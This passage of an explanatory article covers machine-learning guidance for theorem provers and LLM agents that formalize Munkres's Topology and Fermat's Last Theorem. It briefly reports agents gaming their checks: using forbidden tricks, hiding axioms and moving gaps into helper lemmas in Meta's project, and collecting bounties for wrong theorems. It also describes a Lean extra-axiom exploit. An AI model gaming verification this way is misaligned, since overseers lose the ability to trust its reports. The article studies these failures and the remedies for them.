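The new theorems were harder for both systems, but ENIGMA kept its full advantage. This is strong evidence that removing the names worked, especially since ENIGMA had trained on many of the original problems and none of the new ones.

### Inventing strategies for the hardest problems

This left 14,163 problems that no system had solved. In *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (2024), Jakubův, Janota and Urban tried to solve them with cvc5, a solver that works quite differently from E and Vampire. It replaces "for all x" statements with particular cases. From "every even number has an odd successor", it might produce the cases for c and for c + 2. A second component checks whether the cases collected so far contradict each other. If they don't, cvc5 adds more.

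Hundreds of options control which cases cvc5 tries. The researchers used Grackle, a program that generates strategies. Grackle runs all its current strategies on all problems and records where each one does best. It then varies a strategy's options to make it faster on those problems, since the improvement may carry over to problems nobody has solved. The new strategies join the pool and the process repeats. Grackle searched two sets of options, the smaller of which allows about 10^35 strategies. In three week-long runs, it produced 143 strategies. The best solved 3,496 of 16,861 hard problems with 10 minutes for each, 14% more than the best strategy supplied with cvc5.

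Together, the experiments proved 3,021 of the 14,163 unsolved problems and raised the total to 46,738, or 80.7% of the library. The invented strategies account for only part of this gain, because cvc5's existing strategies can solve 1,534 of the 3,021. The rest required new strategies, different premises or a different translation into clauses. The human proofs of the solved problems average 41 lines, so the problems were not trivial. One proof takes 131 lines to show that a family of 14 sets is closed under two operations. It involves many separate cases, which suits cvc5 and probably explains why E and Vampire had failed.

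The 80.7% total again counts every problem that any system has solved in any experiment, regardless of the premises or time limit. It appears to be the latest published total for Mizar.

### Vampire in 2025 and 2026

In *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, Suda (2025) combined the two approaches to guidance. A graph network processes the problem once, before the search starts. Two small networks then score each new clause, one from its derivation, as in Deepire, and the other from its content. The model selects every clause without using Vampire's own selection rules.

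The training differs as well. ENIGMA puts all selected clauses from a search into one pile, whereas Suda's method treats each selection as a separate lesson. If s(C) is the model's score for clause C, the probability of selecting it is

p(C) = e^s(C) / [sum of e^s(D) over all unprocessed clauses D]

Training raises the probability of the unprocessed clauses that end up in the proof. In round 3 of the example above, B and C should score higher than A. In round 8, H should score higher than I and J, which ENIGMA would have ignored.

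Suda tested the method on TPTP, a collection of problems from many fields and sources on which machine learning had rarely helped. With about 10 seconds per problem, guided Vampire solved 20% more unseen problems than the default strategy. On problems both versions solved, it needed on average 5.5 times fewer selections. In a longer training run with a higher time limit, it solved 49 problems that had no previously recorded solution in TPTP.

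The effect was larger still on Mizar, where guidance raised the number of unseen problems solved from 1,543 to 3,101 of 5,000 in the 2026 tests by Chvalovský and colleagues. In the same tests, it raised the number solved by 93.5% on problems from the proof assistant Coq but by only 24.7% on problems from Isabelle. ENIGMA's earlier gain on Isabelle was similar, at 25.5% over E's automatic mode.

The same tests showed that a model trained on one collection usually did worse on another than Vampire with no guidance. The guidance carries over to new concepts, as the good result on new Mizar articles showed, but usually not to a new library. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the models mostly learn to cope with the way each collection encodes its problems. Mizar's translation, for example, expresses types as extra conditions, while Isabelle's attaches labels to terms. Their analysis of individual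 problems has not settled the question. They worked around the limit by training one model on all four collections, which took 17 days. It reached 95% to 101% of the specialised models' performance.

Guidance also adds less when a prover can already try many strategies. On TPTP, a portfolio with both guided and unguided strategies solved 12.2% more problems than an unguided portfolio in about 12 seconds, but only 4.1% more when both could run to the end. The 12.2% gain matters more to hammer users who want answers within seconds.

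### Learning without human proofs

All these systems depend on human-written libraries, at least for theorems and premises. In *Alien Coding* (2023), Thibault Gauthier, Miroslav Olšák and Urban tried a loop that produces its own training data by writing programs to generate the number sequences in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The system starts with random programs and keeps those whose output matches a listed sequence. It trains a neural network on them to translate sequences into programs, uses the network to propose more programs, and repeats. It found programs for more than 78,000 sequences, though a program that matches the listed terms may be wrong for later ones. In *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch* (2025), Gauthier and Urban used a similar loop to prove that pairs of programs compute the same sequence. Such proofs usually need induction, and the hard part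 is finding the right statement to apply it to. The network proposes candidates, the solver Z3 tries to complete a proof with them, and the successful candidates become training data. The loop solved 5,565 of 16,197 problems, while cvc5, Vampire and Z3 without it solved a combined 2,265 in 60 seconds per problem.

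## Language models that formalize textbooks, and how far the result can be trusted

The systems in the previous sections start from theorems that people have written in a formal language. In autoformalization, a machine does this writing too.

### A 25-year forecast

Researchers have tried to make computers read mathematical text since the 1960s. In 2014 Urban and Kaliszyk, with Jiří Vyskočil and Herman Geuvers, proposed that programs should learn from examples how to translate it into formal language. Urban thinks he probably coined the term "auto-formalization" in a talk that year. The early systems, as Bryant and colleagues describe them, combined a probabilistic grammar, which proposes likely readings of a sentence, with type checking and hammers. In 2018 Qingxiang Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban tried neural translation networks instead. They trained these on Mizar text paired with computer-generated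 LaTeX, the format mathematicians use for papers, and the translations were surprisingly good.

In 2014 Urban estimated that usable autoformalization was 25 years away, and he considered that conservative. The estimate now looks far too cautious, because within 12 years language models had formalized the whole general topology part of a standard textbook. In 2018 Urban had already begun to expect an earlier date, but his group did little of the work over the next few years. From 2020 companies with much larger budgets moved into the field, and he mostly turned to provers and conjecturing. He returned to autoformalization in late 2025, when Zarathustra Goertzel reported good results with coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and react to the output. Goertzel used one to produce a full Lean proof of a four-page paper, which took about 13,000 lines.

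### One agent and one prompt

Urban started his own experiment on 21 November 2025, to formalize the general topology part of James Munkres's *Topology*, which has 241 pages in 39 sections. He used OpenAI's Codex agent, mostly running ChatGPT 5.2. It worked in a single Megalodon file that began with Chad Brown's library of basic set theory and numbers. The agent wrote some formal text, ran Megalodon, read the error messages and tried again.

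From 22 December Urban gave the agent almost nothing but one short prompt, to read a file of working rules, follow them exactly and keep going as long as possible. A script sent the prompt again whenever the screen had not changed for 60 seconds, which Urban estimates happened 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. Most of the thought went into the rules, which had reached their 14th version by January. One rule is that the agent should almost never go back to an older copy of the formalization, and should rescue any useful work if it must. The agent had once thrown away 9,000 lines that way, more than a day's work.

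By 4 January 2026 the agent had written 160,000 lines with over 1,500 lemmas and theorems, though some still had gaps. It wrote about 130,000 of those lines in the last two weeks, for which Urban paid about $100, half of a monthly subscription. The computing itself probably cost much more. A tool that prices each call to the model showed the total rising from $1,918 to $2,576 in about 50 hours. At that rate, two weeks of continuous work would cost roughly $4,400.

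The longest proof is of the Tietze extension theorem, which says that a continuous real-valued function on a closed subset of a normal space (one where disjoint closed sets lie inside disjoint open sets) extends to a continuous function on the whole space. Munkres builds the extension as an infinite sum. The first term approximates the function, and each later term removes a third of the remaining error. Proving that the sum is continuous requires facts about uniform convergence. The agent's formal version of these facts relied on complete metric spaces. Munkres defines those in section 43, after the theorem in section 35, and Megalodon rejects any reference to a later definition.

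The agent first tried to do without these facts by writing out the terms one by one, up to the twelfth. This could not work because no finite number of terms removes the whole error. In almost four hours the proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408. The agent then moved the convergence material in front of section 35 and proved what was missing. The finished proof has 10,369 lines and depends directly on 142 earlier definitions and theorems. Urban points out that the gap in the textbook could seriously hinder human formalizers too.

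The agent had other faults besides the stubs and special cases mentioned in the first section. It tended to choose easy lemmas, often from the exercises, and could search endlessly for the next. On 31 December Urban told it that finishing Urysohn's lemma, another major theorem, was its "singular goal for now". It then began to use tricks that the rules normally forbade. He told it to follow the rules as well, and it finished the 3,000-line proof that day. When he later set it to finish the Tietze theorem, he repeated the rules in the prompt and had no such trouble.

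### Four agents, and a second proof assistant

The Megalodon project had passed 350,000 lines by 18 February 2026 but had not reached the end of the book, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban report in *Agent Hunt*. They set up a market to find out whether several agents could share such work without a central plan.

First, one agent wrote 230 definitions and 393 theorem statements from the second part of Munkres, on algebraic topology. It left out the proofs and put a bounty on each theorem according to its estimated difficulty. Four agents, two with OpenAI models and two with Anthropic models, then competed for the bounties in play money. An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10% of its bounty, and could offer bounties of its own for lemmas it needed. Agents could not change existing definitions or statements, since they might otherwise make a theorem trivial and collect its bounty.

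In two days and 15 hours, the file grew from 19,000 to 121,000 lines, or about 39,000 a day, compared with 7,000 a day for the single agent on general topology. The subscriptions cost about $150. The agents used one another's lemmas but also competed. When the agent called Bob had almost finished a 3,716-line proof without reserving the theorem, Alice replaced it with a complete proof and took the bounty. Line counts are a poor measure of mathematical progress, however, and the project remained far from complete. For example, the agents' proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem relied on a theorem about the circle that they had not proved.

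A bad definition was probably part of the reason. The file defined cosine and sine as a pair of continuous functions with certain properties, such as the addition formulas and squares that add up to 1. But the constant functions 1 and 0 have all those properties. The rule against changing definitions, which prevented one kind of cheating, also kept the agents from fixing this definition. They would have had to notice the problem and write a new definition alongside the old one.

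ChatGPT 5.2 and then Claude Opus 4.6 completed the Isabelle version of the general topology between 2 March and 3 April 2026, working on 24 of those days. They produced 85,472 lines with 806 proved results and no gaps. Bryant and colleagues wrote none of the code, but 129 of the 764 messages to Claude came from a person, and 59 of those were corrections.

The group's older research contributed much more to this project than to the first. The agent wrote each proof as an outline with a placeholder at every step, then ran Sledgehammer on all the placeholders at once. Where Sledgehammer failed, the agent split the step into smaller ones. The language model supplied the structure, while premise selection and automated provers supplied most of the details. The agents working in Megalodon hardly used its hammer, which has no premise selection. Isabelle's larger library also helped. The proof of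 the Tietze theorem itself takes 324 lines in Isabelle, and its whole section, including the helper lemmas, takes 3,597.

### Meta and Anthropic

Two companies have done the same kind of work on a larger scale. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's AutoformBot, which coordinates thousands of agents. One plans the work, others write Lean, and others review it. They spent about a week on each of 26 textbooks and formalized 71.3% of the definitions and theorems. The share ranged from 98.9% for a real analysis text to 40% for one on Lie groups. The hardest statements often needed mathematics missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library.

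Anthropic took on a single theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. An Anthropic researcher gave only occasional high-level instructions. The company's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, dates the run to August 2026.

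| Project | Lines | Working time | Result | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology in Megalodon, to 4 January 2026 | 160,000 | about six weeks | major theorems proved, many gaps | about $100 in fees for the last two weeks |
| Topology in Isabelle | 85,472 | 24 active days | all 806 results proved | about $160 in fees for the Claude phase, $8,895 at list prices |
| AutoformBot, 26 textbooks | 483,918 | about a week per book | 2,855 of 4,007 statements | 183 billion tokens |
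| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | complete | 6 billion output tokens |

Line counts are not comparable across languages, and the two token counts measure different things, but the table shows that Urban's experiment was small by industrial standards. Its contribution was to show early on that one person with a subscription and an obscure proof assistant could get this far. The projects also ran into similar problems. Anthropic's agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state, and succeeded on a platform that maps the dependencies between theorems. AutoformBot has such a map, and Urban had added a simple one for his agent.

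In January Urban thought it quite possible that machines would formalize most well-written mathematics textbooks and papers during 2026. That now looks too optimistic. In November Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (*AutoformBench*, 2026) tested nine models on 341 theorems from advanced texts, with a budget of up to $200 per attempt. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, proved 281. The researchers concluded that the methods must become much cheaper before they can cover the mathematical literature.

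A formalized book is also not the same as a good library. When Chow (2026), in *Autoformalization using Megalodon*, asked Lean users about Urban's experiment, one replied that a well-designed library has many uses besides checking that statements are correct. The Isabelle version, for example, defines topology from scratch in a way that does not fit Isabelle's existing library.

### What the checker settles

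People can trust the theorem without reading the 13 million lines of Lean, which probably nobody will do. Lean checked the finished proof, and Anthropic confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. That statement is short, and anyone who knows school algebra can understand it. Wiles's original proof was much harder to verify. Several mathematicians had been studying it intensively for two months in 1993 when one of them found a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to close.

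The best argument for formal proof as a basis for trustworthy AI is that people can safely use a proof from a system they have no reason to trust. Brown and colleagues designed their market on this principle. They call the agents "untrusted" and rely on proof checking and fixed statements to keep the file consistent.

Models also do much better when they can use the checker. On 230 of the AutoformBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had to fill a single gap. It succeeded on 163 when it could run Lean and revise its proof, but on only 6 when it had to answer at once without tools. Without a checker, a user would have had to work out which 6 of the 230 answers were correct.

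### Whether the statement is the right one

Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually easy case because its statement needs almost no definitions, and a topology textbook is harder. Human reviewers checked three chapters of the Isabelle version in detail and sampled the rest, and Bryant and colleagues call the result "correct but rough". The most basic definition, that of a topology, did not require the open sets of a space X to be subsets of X. The sets ∅, {0}, {1} and {0, 1} therefore counted as a topology on {0}, although {1} is not a subset of {0}. The small theorem from the first section, that every open set is a subset of X, is false under this definition.

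The reviewers found no proved theorem that was wrong. However, the formal definition of a topology also admits some things that are not topologies. Theorems that assume "T is a topology on X" still cover every real topology, but a theorem that concludes this proves less than it seems to. Other statements were weaker than the book's. For example, Munkres proves that the product of any finite number of compact spaces is compact, while the Isabelle theorem covers only two spaces. One lemma was labeled with a number from the book but proved something else.

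The best figure for how often this happens comes from *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a system that turns long mathematical texts into Lean. Two experts judged 2,023 of 2,089 formal statements acceptable, or 96.8%, but the other 66 had also passed Lean's checks. Even a few errors in definitions can do a lot of damage. Rammal and colleagues found that agents sometimes replaced a difficult concept with an oversimplified one, which then affected many later statements.

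AutoformBot's 71.3% is less certain, because language models judged whether the statements were faithful. Human experts who inspected one book broadly agreed with the models. The figure also counts a theorem as formalized if its own proof is complete, even when it relies on another theorem from the book whose proof has a gap.

Urban's experiment gives a reason for caution about such judges. He had ChatGPT assess 30 major results, with a warning that the assessments might be wrong. One was the theorem about products of compact spaces, whose Megalodon version also covers only two spaces. ChatGPT praised its "nontrivial induction" and missed that the statement was too narrow. The error is mathematically minor, since the general theorem follows easily, but a judge is supposed to catch errors of this kind. For AutoformBench, Arnal and colleagues had mathematicians write every statement and other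 experts review it. This is safer, but it requires much of the human labour that autoformalization was supposed to save.

Even when a formal statement is faithful and its proof is valid, the original argument may be invalid, because the formal proof may use a different argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Euclid, who proves by contradiction that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Lean accepts a short proof by reflection that uses none of Euclid's steps. When the researchers made the formal proofs follow Euclid sentence by sentence, they found at least 52 gaps in the first three books of the *Elements*. Checking an AI system's reasoning, and not only its conclusion, requires this stricter kind of formalization.

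### Axioms and unchecked answers

A proof can also pass because it relies on an extra axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a proof of a few lines that Lean displayed as correct. The security company had found a function for cutting up text whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. From that contradiction it could derive anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel, the small program that checks each step, worked correctly. The proof used an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code, which appears as an extra axiom when a user lists the axioms behind the proof. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Anthropic's proof avoids this weakness because it uses only the standard axioms.

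Users therefore have to check that list, and agents can make this difficult. In Meta's project, some agents hid axioms deep in the code or moved gaps into helper lemmas. Stricter reviewing reduced this, but the remaining agents hid axioms in subtler ways. Rammal and colleagues responded with a program that traces everything each theorem depends on.

Another risk is that no proof assistant rechecks some answers, such as those from Megalodon's hammer. This hardly affected the topology experiments because the agents used the hammer so little. However, one agent in the bounty market ran the wrong version of Megalodon, committed wrong theorems and collected bounties for them until a person noticed. AutoformBench guards against such problems by checking each solution in a fresh copy of the project and then again with a second, independently written kernel.

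### Tasks without a specification

All these weaknesses have remedies because mathematics gives a definite statement to check. Even in mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research*, a checked proof does not show that a result is new or important. For most of what AI systems do, nobody has a formal statement of success. Engineers could write a specification for the seL4 kernel, but no one knows how to write one for good medical advice or an honest summary.

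A proof checker also doesn't restrict what an agent does besides writing proofs. Urban let his agent use any tool, so he ran it in a sandbox that cut it off from the rest of the computer. It did no serious harm, but it mixed up files and locations often enough that he felt the sandbox was justified. His and his colleagues' papers on autoformalization take a practical approach to safety, using isolation, backups and rules that a program can enforce.

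Other researchers want to extend proof to AI systems that act in the world. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Christian Szegedy, who had worked with Urban on DeepMath. It calls for a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The main objection is that the proof can be trusted only as far as the model is accurate, and nobody has an accurate formal model of human bodies or societies. Supporters reply that the model can allow for uncertainty, so that the proof limits the probability of harm, and that the method can be used first in narrow areas. This reply is reasonable for a power grid controller, because engineers understand the physics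 of the grid well, but much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, which may receive any request and affect people in ways that no one has modelled.
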